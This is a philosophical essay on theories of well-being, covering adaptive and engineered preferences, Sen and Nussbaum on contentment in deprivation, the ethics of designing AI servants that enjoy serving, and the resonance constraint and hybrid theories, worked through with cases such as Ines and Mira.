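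Ira's case is unclear because, as Heathwood acknowledges, friendship may require caring about your friend, so Ira may not have had any friendships. An objectivist could also say that permission to drive a little faster adds so little to Charlie's freedom that we wouldn't notice its value. The examples support the resonance constraint, the requirement that nothing can be good for a person if it would leave her entirely cold even when she was informed. But they don't show that someone who enjoys her friends benefits only from the enjoyment.

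### What belongs on the list, and why

An objectivist who thinks that several things are good for people has to say which. The philosopher William Frankena listed many, including life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, power, adventure and a good reputation. Heathwood shortens the list by returning to Giles in his coma. Giles would gain nothing from living one more day without waking, so life comes off the list. He would also gain nothing from briefly hearing a faint hum that he neither liked nor disliked, so consciousness comes off too. But if he woke briefly and was happy to see his family, that does seem good for him.

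Other lists are shorter. James Griffin's consists roughly of accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations, while Martha Nussbaum's includes bodily integrity and play. The overlap between the philosophers' lists is some evidence that they have found real goods. Heathwood's alternative explanation is that objectivists may be writing down their own tastes and treating them as facts about everyone.

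It is also hard to say why a list contains just the items it does. If a theorist explained five goods by a feature they share, that feature would be the only basic good and the list would be unnecessary. Heathwood doesn't count this against list theories in particular, because hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good without appealing to something more basic either. That seems right, but accepting a list of five still means accepting five unexplained claims, and nearly everyone already accepts the hedonist's claim that pleasure is good.

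*Perfectionists* try to improve on a list of goods by deriving the goods from human nature. They hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she develops the traits that make her human. The difficulty is choosing the traits. Only humans seem to cry from emotion, but perfecting this ability makes nobody better off. Taking up space is essential to being human, but growing larger does not improve your life. Jealousy and vanity are typical of humans too. Perfectionists could count only the admirable traits, such as curiosity and compassion, but then they would be listing goods again instead of deriving them from human nature.

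A list theorist has to compare very different goods. Some philosophers think that a pleasure and a piece of understanding have no common measure, so it makes no sense to ask which is better for someone. Heathwood replies that some comparisons are easy. One lick of a lollipop is worth less than a lifetime of fully understanding quantum mechanics, and a wonderful snow day with friends is worth more than briefly half-understanding why a student was late. These cases show that the two goods can be compared, but not how to compare them when the answer is less obvious.

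### What objectivists say about Ines

Objectivists can agree that Ines's life is good and, if contentment is on their list of goods, that her satisfaction is part of what makes it good. To find out whether she has a shortfall, they need to know what the treatment would change. If it would give her deeper friendships and a much better understanding of the world, her life could be far better for her even if she still rated it 9.

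Whether the treatment would improve her life, and by how much, depends on the weights. Suppose it would give her understanding that one theorist values at 20 points but reduce her pleasure by 6 points. Her total would rise from 85 to 99. A second theorist with the same list gives understanding a quarter of that weight, so she would gain 5 points, lose 6, and end up at 84. Both theorists are objectivists, but only the first agrees with Ines that the treated life would be far better.

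Objectivism can also give her a reason to refuse. If the clinic's treatment turned out to be an experience machine, she would lose her friends, her work and her knowledge of the world. An objectivist would say that these losses could leave her worse off than she is now, even though she would never notice them and might well be right that life would feel far better inside the machine.

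## Satisfaction that comes from lowered or designed wants

A clinic could raise Ines's rating to 10 without improving anything in her life, by changing her wants so that the life she already has meets them all. Something similar can happen without a clinic. Suppose that at twenty Ines wanted to be a concert cellist, was failing at it, and rated her life 6. By forty she no longer wants that career, and she rates her life 9 though it is otherwise much the same. Her rating has gone up because her standard has come down, and nobody reading the survey could distinguish this from an improvement in her life.

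### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox sees some grapes hanging out of reach, declares them sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, made the fox the standard illustration of an *adaptive preference*, a want that a person has shaped, usually without noticing, to fit poor options. The title chapter presents the case as a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. If someone fenced off the vine, these utilitarians would count no loss to the fox, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify the fence.

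In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton explains that if people's wants could adapt without limit, any policy would end up satisfying them. The instruction to satisfy people's wants would then no longer help anyone decide what to do. Holton also points out that the fable is slightly misleading because the fox comes to believe something false about the grapes. He could have stopped wanting them without that belief, and his wants would have matched what he could get just as well.

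La Fontaine's version of the fable ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. The question is reasonable, since wanting grapes he can't reach will only make him miserable. Elster accepts that adjusting one's wants can be sensible, and calls the deliberate kind *character planning*. A dancer with a ruined knee might decide to learn choreography and work at caring about it. Elster thinks that adaptation like the fox's undermines a person's autonomy, while character planning can support it.

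The two are hard to tell apart in principle, since in both cases a person's wants change because of what she believes she can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations of the difference in Elster's work and rejects all of them. Elster sometimes calls the fox's change purely causal, but the dancer's change has causes too. He sometimes seems to object that the fox's change is unconscious, but hunger and tiredness also arise without our planning them, and eating and sleeping don't threaten autonomy. He also suggests that blind drives shape the fox's wants, whereas in character planning a person's preferences about her own wants shape them. Colburn replies with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and also wants not to have such disobedient wants. If the second want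 suppressed the first, she would seem less autonomous.

Colburn's own explanation is that adaptation involves *covert influence*, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox couldn't keep thinking the grapes were sour if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas the dancer can know exactly why she took up choreography and still love it.

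This gives Ines a way to check her own satisfaction. Suppose she stopped wanting a concert career because she persuaded herself that concert cellists lead empty lives. If she would drop that belief if she learned where it came from, her change of heart was like the fox's. If she can say that she wasn't good enough, looked for something else and is glad she did, it was like the dancer's. But passing the test shows only that her wants are her own. A prisoner might train himself to love his cell, knowing why he is doing it, and still be much better off outside.

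### Contentment in deprivation

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has been the most influential critic of judging the welfare of poor and oppressed people by their satisfaction. Sumner's hopeless beggar and dominated housewife, whose satisfaction fails the autonomy condition, come from Sen. He argues that people with very little often survive by taking pleasure in small mercies and wanting only what seems achievable. Measuring their welfare by their happiness, or by how many of their wants they satisfy, therefore makes their deprivation look much smaller than it is. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being.

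One of Sen's examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. It is very unlikely that the widows were so much healthier. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned to expect so little that they didn't think their ailments were worth reporting.

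*Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum, 2001) describes women in a poor part of India who lacked clean water and had not protested. After a programme designed to make them aware of their situation, they were much more discontented and began asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Judged by a satisfaction survey at that point, the programme would have failed. Nussbaum thinks it succeeded, and that we can see this only if we are prepared to say that some things people might want are more central to a good human life than others.

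A desire theorist can describe the same women differently. Perhaps they always wanted clean water, in the sense that they would have chosen it over dirty water, but didn't ask for it because they didn't know anyone could provide it. The programme would then have informed them about their options without changing their basic wants. This seems at least as likely as Nussbaum's description, since most people need little persuading that clean water is better than dirty water. If this is right, the case is strong evidence against using satisfaction to measure welfare but weak evidence against desire theory.

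### Whether an adapted want is a bad one

The philosopher Serene Khader objects to treating people in these situations as though oppression had damaged their judgement. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who arranges for her ten-year-old daughter to marry. She knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it is good for her daughter, but she cannot feed the girl, whose survival depends on marrying a man with money. The mother chooses sensibly among terrible options. The article disputes the prevailing view that forced choices of this kind are adaptive preferences. The article seems right, because the mother still wants what she always wanted for her daughter. Trying to correct her values would take time that could be spent finding food.

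Khader thinks a preference calls for intervention when it conflicts with a basic level of flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions. The third condition guards against hasty diagnosis by excluding preferences that would survive scrutiny and better conditions. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader wants public institutions to help people achieve their own deep desires for flourishing without denying their agency. Her standard of flourishing is objective, but she expects most people in these situations already to want what it recommends.

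Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This is easy to accept in everyday cases. Someone who grows up far from the sea and comes to love hillwalking has adapted to what was available, but few people would think her walks do her less good as a result.

Dorsey (2018) goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, arguing that if the preferences in the standard examples are problematic, which he leaves open, it can't be because they are adaptive. Imagine two women who want nothing more than plain food and a place to sleep. One gave up wanting more because she had no chance of getting it, while the other was born rich and has always had simple tastes. If so little is enough for the second woman, it is hard to see why the first woman's history should make it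 bad for her. If it isn't enough, the problem is that both women have too little, whatever their histories.

In reply, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that some adaptive preferences rest on an error of reasoning. The fox makes such an error, because whether he can reach the grapes has no bearing on how they taste. But this reply applies only to people who reason as he does. Someone who merely loses interest in what she can't have has made no mistake, so if her contentment with very little is a problem, it must be for some other reason.

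Elizabeth Barnes raises a different worry in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). When disabled people say they are content and would not choose to be otherwise, other people often explain this away as adaptation. Barnes objects that calling this preference adaptive in the troubling sense assumes that disability leaves people worse off, which is what they deny. By the same reasoning, a society that thought it bad to be gay could dismiss every gay person who was glad to be gay. If Barnes is right, we need independent grounds for thinking that people are badly off before we discount their satisfaction. We have such grounds for Sen's widows, because untreated illness is painful and shortens lives. Patients who adapt to a colostomy are a harder case, since current and former patients disagree about how bad it is.

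Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another, because some experiences transform what people care about. A mountaineer might be appalled at the prospect of a quiet life spent gardening, then take up gardening after an accident and come to love it. His new want looks bad for him by the standards he held before the accident, but he now cares about gardening, and it would be odd to tell him that it does him no good.

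### Knowing of a better life and being unable to imagine one

Marta grew up in an isolated community that teaches girls that no woman anywhere chooses her own work or husband. Like Ines, she rates her life 9, but she doesn't believe that a much better one is available. If someone helped her leave, she might gain far more than Ines would from the treatment. If Marta is at 30 and could be at 85, her shortfall is 55. Her belief isn't evidence that no better life is available, because her upbringing would have led her to believe that whether or not it was true.

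Ines's satisfaction is not sour grapes about the treatment, because she still thinks the treated life would be far better. She also has no limit to adapt to, since the treatment is safe and free. Her standard may still have fallen for other reasons long before she heard of the clinic, as the story about the cello suggests. But unlike Marta, she knows of an alternative and has still kept her rating of 9. That makes her rating better evidence than Marta's that her present life is good, but it does not reduce her shortfall of 14.

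We can't find out how good Marta's life is by asking her the survey question more carefully. We could show her how women live elsewhere and see whether her rating falls, as satisfaction fell among the women Nussbaum describes. A fall would not be conclusive, since people can be dazzled by unfamiliar lives and envy them. But if she learned that she could choose her work, chose it, and later said that she would never go back, we would have good reason to discount her original rating of 9.

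### Wants made to order

People do not usually choose how their wants adapt, and adaptation is seldom complete. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider what might happen if people could choose. The essay is from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, and is about how easily humanity could reach a future nearly as good as the best it could feasibly achieve.

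Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people often think their lives would be almost as good as possible if only they had some particular thing, then decide they need more once they get it. This would at least keep people aware that there was room for improvement. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future could lose most of its potential value without making anyone in it discontented. With enough technology, people could engineer their own preferences, and those of their children, so that they would be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre" circumstances.

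This could happen without anyone intending harm. Parents generally want their children to be happy, and a child with modest wants is easier to make happy. If each generation chose wants for the next that were slightly easier to satisfy, every parent would have a contented child, and no child would complain. Discontent is one of the ways people discover that something is missing, so a society that had engineered it away would find the mistake hard to detect, let alone correct.

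To call the circumstances mediocre, though, we have to assume that satisfying people's wants isn't enough to make their lives go as well as they could. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the main theories of welfare have similar practical implications today, because money, education and health help people on all of them. They expect these implications to diverge for a civilisation that can design its members.

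### One person, two possible sets of wants

Suppose Mira's parents can choose, before she is born, what she will want as an adult. Either way, her life will contain the same six important things, including close friends and an understanding of physics, and the same ten small comforts, such as a soft bed and music at breakfast. If they give her *demanding* wants, she will want ten important things, each with a strength of 10, and get six of them. If they give her *easy* wants, she will want only the ten comforts, each with a strength of 2, and get them all.

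This section follows *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* in counting a want as satisfied if what the person wants is the case, whether or not she knows it or feels fulfilled.

| Theory | Demanding wants | Easy wants | Better for Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire theory, share of wants met | 60% | 100% | Easy |
| Desire theory, total strength of met wants | 60 | 20 | Demanding |
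| Desire theory, met minus unmet | 60 − 40 = 20 | 20 − 0 = 20 | Neither |
| Antifrustrationism | −40 | 0 | Easy |
| Life satisfaction theory | About 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | Easy |
| Hedonism | Pleasure from six things, pain from missing four | Mild pleasure from ten | Depends on the feelings |
| Objective list theory | Six important goods | Six important goods | Neither, apart from any difference in pleasure |
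| Hybrid theory | Six important goods that she cares about | Ten comforts that she cares about | Demanding |

Desire theory gives three different answers, depending on how we add up the wants. Counting the share of wants met gives absurd results, because Mira's parents could guarantee her a perfect score by giving her just one want, for air. Counting the total strength of met wants favours the demanding set, but only because of the numbers in the example. If her parents made the ten easy wants as strong as the demanding ones, so that she longed for a soft bed as much as other people long for friends, the easy set would score 100 against 60 and would also win on the other two counts. So a simple desire theorist has no lasting objection to designed contentment, because a designer who can choose what someone wants can presumably also choose how much she wants it.

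The life satisfaction theory favours the easy wants if Mira's ratings follow the share of her wants that she satisfies. Sumner's autonomy condition doesn't obviously change this. If it disqualifies satisfaction whenever someone else chose the person's standards, it disqualifies Mira's either way, because her parents chose both sets of wants. A follower of Sumner might say that demanding wants are more likely to include a wish to think critically about her own standards, but her parents could leave that wish out of the demanding set or add it to the easy one.

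Hedonists need to know how the two lives would feel. The four unmet wants might torment the demanding Mira, or the other six might bring her so much joy that she hardly minded. Tranquilists like Gloor would ask only whether she had cravings, so they would prefer the easy wants unless the unmet ones never troubled her.

On the objective list theory, Mira is equally well off if she has the same friends and the same knowledge either way, because these are good for her whether she wants them or not. This may be surprising, since objectivists are usually the first to object to designed contentment. They should worry instead about what the easy wants would lead her to do. Someone who cared only about comforts would be unlikely to spend years learning physics or travel across the country to see a friend in hospital, so in practice she would probably lose most of the six. Perhaps, like Heathwood's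 Ira, she would not even count as having friends.

Hybrid theorists can object to the easy wants themselves, because Mira would care only about her bed and her breakfast while surrounded by worthwhile things. So Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry is strongest on the hybrid theory. On the objective list theory, the worry is about the effects of easy wants, and most of the other theories in the table do not support it.

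### Artificial beings that enjoy serving

Mira's parents have her interests at heart, but a company that built artificial servants would choose their wants to suit its customers. Many people expect that some future AI systems might have moral status, meaning they would matter morally for their own sake. If so, would it be wrong to design them to enjoy working for us?

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen argues that it need not be wrong to design robots that want to serve human ends. (He is not the Petersen who criticises Sumner.) He found little philosophical writing on the question, and a consensus that unpaid labour by robots as intelligent as humans would be a new form of slavery. He replies that these robots, unlike slaves, would be doing what they most wanted to do. He also compares them with labradors, which people have bred to enjoy fetching things for hunters,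 and few people think that this breeding wrongs the dogs.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to some of these designs in a 2020 paper, especially servants that would sacrifice their own existence to satisfy a trivial human wish. They argue that the designers of such a servant have made a being that lacks self-respect, because it fails to recognise that it matters as much as the people it serves. They also propose that designers leave AI systems with moral status open to developing other values. Their argument about self-respect applies less clearly to a servant that would never give up its life for a trivial wish.

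In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) tries to extend the objection to all willing servants by considering the version that is easiest to defend, in which AIs about as intelligent as humans take joy in their work. Nobody asks them to do anything wrong, and they can leave whenever they like, though they never want to. Their designers gave them the desire to serve from the beginning, so it did not replace any earlier desires. Their only limitation is that everything they want is connected with serving. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy.

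The servant's wants are troubling partly because they all come from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares this with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Hill thinks she lacks self-respect, yet even she presumably has some wants of her own, unlike the servant. The servant's wants are also troubling because it was made to have them to suit its makers, and this would be troubling even if the wants were less servile.

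Human wants also have outside causes, such as genes and parents, so Bales needs to explain why these causes don't impair autonomy. One answer he considers draws on Alfred Mele's story of a dean who hypnotises Beth, a relaxed graduate student, until her mind closely resembles that of her hard-working colleague Ann. On Mele's account, Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because a person's wants are compelled if others implanted them and she is practically unable to shed them. Humans may be unable to shed their desire for food, but they can give up many other wants, whereas the servant cannot give up any, because it has no contrary desire that could lead it to change. Bales prefers a second answer, that an outside influence impairs autonomy when it shows a lack of respect for the person's agency, as creating someone as a tool for your own purposes does. But a god who designed people for their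 own flourishing, and left them free to decide how to pursue it, might not impair their autonomy.

A defender of willing servants can reply that they have nothing to complain about, because their lives are full of joy and they wouldn't exist if designers hadn't built them to serve. Bales answers that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. It can be wrong for a husband to change his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, even if she ends up no worse off. In a more extreme case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child purely to sell into slavery. Most people think this is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all.

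These cases show that the reply fails as a general defence, but they don't show how bad willing servitude is. The enslaved child will live under coercion and probably wants to be free. Bales's servants are not coerced and don't want to be free, which makes their case less horrifying. Bales acknowledges that his argument depends on contested assumptions, chiefly that a person's autonomy depends partly on relations with others and on how she came to have her wants. He also worries that he may be projecting human needs onto very different minds. His conclusion doesn't rule out an AI that serves people to some extent and also has a broad range of wants that it can revise.

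Even if Bales is right that creating willing servants is wrong, it doesn't follow that their lives go badly for them. Bales counts autonomy as a central good in a life well lived, which is an objectivist claim. A subjectivist can reply that autonomy is no good to a servant who has never cared about it, and still think that making such a servant is disrespectful. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoyed its life and wanted to do its work. Separately, they worry that digital beings treated as property could be much worse off than they might have been, even if they never suffered. Bales suggests in passing that the servant's joy might itself be a harm, because joy is an unfitting response to having one's autonomy impaired. That is hard to accept, because it implies that making the servant miserable would improve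 its life in that respect, and it would be strange to do that for the servant's sake.

### Replacing the wants someone already has

A newly designed being has no earlier wants to override, but Ines does. Suppose the clinic's treatment turned out to work by replacing her wants. She would stop caring about her friends and the cello and want only to solve chess problems, which she would do happily for the rest of her life. Would that be better for her?

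*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* uses an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse Sam, his family, philosophy and mountain biking, and has a happy life. In the essay's version, a pill would make him abandon all of these and want only to read about science. Nobody would deceive him, and over his lifetime he would be better off by every subjective measure, including pleasure and the satisfaction of his desires. If the best life for someone is the one with the highest total on such a measure, he should take the pill. Rawls objected that theories like this turn people into "bare persons", who are ready to drop any loyalty when a more satisfying life is available.

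The essay argues that if the man would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him, because he would lose nearly everything he now cares about. He would be glad afterward, but that gladness would exist only because he took the pill, and nobody has to take account of attitudes that will never exist if he refuses. On the essay's view, as on antifrustrationism and St. Jules's account of interests, we have reason to satisfy the wants people already have but no reason to give them new wants just so that we can satisfy those wants.

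We sometimes override people's present wishes for their own good, as when parents make a child go to the dentist. The essay replies that the child will care about her teeth later whatever her parents do, so they are only giving weight to attitudes she will have anyway. This handles the dentist well but has trouble with education. Suppose Ines loves the cello only because her parents made her keep taking lessons that she hated at first. If we ignore attitudes that depend on our own choice, her love of the cello cannot count in favour of the lessons, yet most people would think the lessons did her a great deal of good.

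The essay considers and rejects a compromise in which new wants count only if the gain passes some threshold, say 20 points. Ines would go from 85 to 99 by becoming a chess enthusiast, and a gain of 14 would not justify losing everything she now cares about. A severely depressed woman, at 20, might have lost interest in nearly everything. If a treatment gave her new interests and took her to 80, the gain of 60 would pass easily. The essay objects that outsiders would still be imposing their own measure on people who don't share it. That is a serious worry about forcing anyone to take a pill, but it is less persuasive as a claim about what would be good for the depressed woman, who may have few wants left for the treatment to violate. The threshold does need a justification, and 20 is only an example.

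Another option is to deny that we can compare how well the man does by his old attitudes with how well he would do by his new ones. Arneson notes that on this view we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who swallowed such a pill by accident. The essay points out that we would also have no reason, on the friend's behalf, to prevent the accident, which is hard to believe.

Whether replacing someone's wants is bad for them also depends on who does it and why. If Ines decided she would rather be a person who loved chess, and worked at becoming one, she would be acting on a want she already has and planning her own character, as the injured dancer did. If the clinic changed her without telling her, it would be treating her as the dean treated Beth. She might end up the same contented chess player either way, and Terlazzo's point about time would then apply to her, because chess would now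 be what she cared about and solving a difficult problem would be good for her. If a friend then forced an antidote on her, the friend would be replacing her wants against her wishes a second time.

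## Whether a life can be better for someone who does not want it

Ines the chess player at least loved chess. Suppose the treatment would instead give her a deep understanding of physics, which has never interested her, without changing what she wants. She believes objectivists about welfare when they say that this understanding would make her life far better, but the prospect doesn't appeal to her. If physics still didn't interest her after the treatment, it is hard to see how her life would be better *for her*.

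Heathwood gives another case like Doualy's. Henry learns a great deal about insects because a philosopher lists knowledge as a basic good. But he will never care about any of it or have a use for it, and he seems to have gained nothing.

### What the resonance constraint requires

Peter Railton gave the best-known statement of this idea, the resonance constraint, in *Facts and Values* (1986). He wrote that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have a connection with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. To think otherwise, he wrote, would be to hold "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

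The constraint is weaker than it may seem. It applies only to basic goods, so a filling can benefit someone who hates the dentist. It states only a necessary condition, so Ines's liking something does not by itself make it good for her. Because the person must be rational and aware, her indifference to physics may count for little if it comes from one bad teacher at school. Railton's wording is also unclear about when she has to feel the attraction. Physics might bore her now but delight her after the treatment, and then the treated life would engage her while she was living it. The constraint is a serious obstacle only if physics would bore her even once she understood it.

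Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, distinguishes several possible requirements that share one name: a good must fit the person, must not alienate her, must not leave her emotionally cold, or must be something she has deemed good on her own authority. Alwood sets aside fit, because it is a metaphor that still needs explaining, and authority, because objectivists already deny that a person's authority settles what is good for her, so appealing to it begs the question against them. Heathwood similarly concedes that Railton's statement comes close to restating subjectivism. He therefore adds the case of Henry, because people can judge, without first accepting a theory, that Henry gained nothing.

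### What a fully informed Ines would want for her

Railton's own account of welfare tries to respect the constraint while allowing that people can be wrong about what is good for them. To apply it to Ines, we imagine a version of her who has full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, including what the treated life would be like, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning. On his account, something is good for Ines if this adviser would want herself to want it, for its own sake, were she in the actual Ines's place.

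The question has to be about what the adviser wants for Ines, because the two need different things. The adviser doesn't need the clinic's information leaflet, since she already knows everything in it, but she would want Ines to read it.

On this account, Ines could be indifferent to physics and still be missing out, if the adviser would want her to take it up. Railton adds that the views we would have with better knowledge and reasoning would "induce an internal resonance in us as we now are". If so, Ines should feel some pull towards physics when she hears the advice and the reasons for it. If she understands the reasons perfectly and feels nothing, either the advice was mistaken or Railton is wrong about the pull.

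David Sobel, Wall's co-author, argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single adviser could have the information the account requires. Reading about a life isn't enough to know what it is like, so the adviser would have to live it, along with every other life open to Ines. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she cannot find out what it is like to live as Marta does, because Marta has never known any other life and the adviser has known hundreds. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end, she will have lived each life as it really is, but she must then judge them all from a point of view that belongs to none of them. She might look on any ordinary life, including Ines's, much as we look on life after a severe brain injury, and advise her accordingly.

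Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raises a related objection. What a person can appreciate depends on her character. A shy woman who treasures solitude and a sociable one who can't bear it experience an empty house differently, and nobody can be both at once. So an adviser with a definite character will fail to appreciate some of the lives. An adviser without one is no longer recognisably Ines, and it is unclear why Ines should care what such a person would want for her.

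These objections are strongest when the adviser has to rank every possible life. They are weaker for Ines, who has only two lives to compare and, after the treatment, could remember the first while living the second. They still have some force, because she would remember the first life as someone who now understood physics, and the case of former colostomy patients suggests that such memories can be very misleading.

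Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, raises a further objection to Rawls's version of the idea. A person's informed preferences may differ at 18, 50 and 85, since appetites and sensibilities change even when information doesn't. Raibley also doubts that anyone has explained what full information is, or why having it would improve a person's preferences.

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, raises a more basic objection. The adviser might want something for Ines that has nothing to do with Ines's welfare, such as spending her life on a dull but important experiment because the world needs the result. To exclude such wishes, we have to say that the adviser wants whatever would improve Ines's welfare, which requires us to know already what welfare is. Shogenji accepts that an informed adviser is a good guide to welfare once another theory has defined it.

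In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati proposes that the adviser's wishes count only if the person herself cares about what someone in the adviser's position would want. Ines might defer to a calm and well-read version of herself, but not to one whose tastes the clinic had already altered. This seems right but incomplete. Informed preference explains how Ines can be missing out if she is indifferent to physics because she knows nothing about it, but the adviser has little to tell her if she knows enough about physics and simply has other tastes.

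### Whether a person can be a stranger to her own good

Objectivists can respond more boldly by denying that alienation is as intolerable as Railton thinks. Alwood argues that every theory of welfare has to allow some alienation. Suppose that a simple desire theory is true, and that John keeps getting the ordinary things he wants but is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Each time, he wrongly denies that these things have done him any good. His emotions may also fail to match his welfare. John is substantially alienated from his own good. People can be dogmatically attached to a mistaken view of welfare whichever theory is true, so every theory will allow cases like his.

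This shows that Ines could be wrong about how well her life is going. But John wanted the things he got, whereas Ines's complaint is that physics would not appeal to her at all. Alwood accepts that a ban on *complete* alienation is plausible. But it doesn't help subjectivists much, because a hedonist who thinks that pleasure is good whatever one's attitudes can say that nobody is completely alienated from her own pleasure. *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?* argues similarly that subjectivism violates the constraint on a broad reading and allows a good deal of alienation on a narrow one, while objective hedonism can satisfy the constraint.

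Alwood favours the requirement that a good must not leave the person emotionally cold, and takes this to mean that she must have some pleasant feeling about it. On this reading, the requirement rules out several theories it is usually used to defend. A simple desire theory fails because it implies that someone who hoped for the recovery of Parfit's sick stranger benefits from it even if she never hears of it. Railton's account also fails, because an adviser can want something for Ines that gives her no pleasant feeling.

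Some objectivists fail the test too. John Finnis holds that taking part in a basic good benefits a person even when it is "emotionally dry, subjectively unsatisfying". But an objectivist can pass by building pleasure into every item on the list, so that friendship, for example, benefits only people who enjoy it. On that view Ines may gain a great deal from physics, but nothing if it bores her.

In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo also asks how strong the constraint should be. On a common version, a thing is good for someone only if she values it. Fanciullo imagines a person who is always enjoying herself, eating, dancing and reading, but who does not value these experiences. This version implies that she is no better off than someone who spends her life staring at a wall and feeling nothing. Like the sophisticated theories that Lin criticises, it also leaves out babies and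 dogs.

Fanciullo contrasts this person with Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family is toxic, and whose religion only shames her. It would be intolerable to insist that these things are good for her anyway, because nothing about them attracts her. So Fanciullo proposes a weaker constraint: something is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling on her part. Motivation alone is not enough. Warren Quinn described a man who has an urge to turn on any radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about doing so, and Fanciullo denies that turning one on makes him better off.

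Fanciullo's version seems the most reasonable of these. It explains why Henry gained nothing from his insects, and it doesn't imply that a person must approve of everything that benefits her. If Ines thought physics was a waste of time but was fascinated by it on some evenings, those evenings could still be good for her.

It is less clear why we should accept even this much. In *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, Dorsey (2017) observes that nearly everyone finds it plausible that a good must resonate with the person it is good for, but that there is surprisingly little reason to believe it. He defends judgement subjectivism himself, and he goes on to offer an argument for the idea. Fanciullo thinks this argument is probably the best justification available for the strict version, but still rejects that version because of what it implies. For now, the constraint rests largely on cases like Henry's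 and Ann's, which are persuasive but show only that some goods do not benefit people who are indifferent to them.

### Counting both worth and engagement

Parfit ends *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* by suggesting, without fully endorsing it, that each side may have seen half of the truth. Perhaps a person gets little good from pleasure in worthless things or from knowledge without any pleasure, and benefits instead from having worthwhile things that she enjoys or wants. Shelly Kagan explored such a hybrid theory in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009). Kagan worries that, on a purely objective theory, someone could be extremely well off while utterly miserable, and therefore requires that the person enjoy the good things in her life and that her enjoyment be a response to what makes them good.

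The simplest formula for a hybrid theory multiplies the two:

welfare = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *w* is how much a thing is worth and *e* is how engaged the person is with it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If either is 0, the thing adds nothing. Suppose Ines's friendships are worth 45 and her cello playing 40, and she is completely engaged with both. Understanding physics is worth 14. She also loves hot baths, which on this theory have no worth of their own.

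| What the life contains | Worth | Present life | Treated life, physics delights her | Treated life, physics leaves her cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendships | 45 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 45 × 1 = 45 | 45 × 1 = 45 |
| Playing the cello | 40 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Understanding physics | 14 | none | 14 × 1 = 14 | 14 × 0 = 0 |
| Hot baths | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
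| Welfare | | 85 | 99 | 85 |

If physics interested her only half as much, she would be at 92. So her shortfall could be anything from 0 to 14, depending on how she would feel about physics after the treatment. Her present indifference matters only as evidence of how she would feel then. This result is attractive because it explains why we hesitate to tell her that she is missing out before we know whether she would enjoy physics.

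The formula also has some unattractive results. It gives no weight to Ines's baths, although they surely make her life a little better, and it doesn't distinguish between kinds of engagement. *Fit and Wellbeing* argues that a good benefits a person only if she responds to it with a fitting attitude, so that someone who is embarrassed by an achievement gets nothing from it. If Ines loved physics only because it impressed people at parties, she might score a full 1 for engagement while missing most of what makes physics worth knowing.

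Multiplying worth by engagement fails for things that are bad for people. Suppose a colleague bullies Ines, and we give this a worth of −10. She hates it, so her engagement is −1, and the product is +10, which means the bullying improves her life because she hates it. We could set engagement to 0 whenever someone dislikes a thing, but then the bullying would not count against her welfare. A hybrid theory needs a separate account of what is bad for people, in which suffering counts directly.

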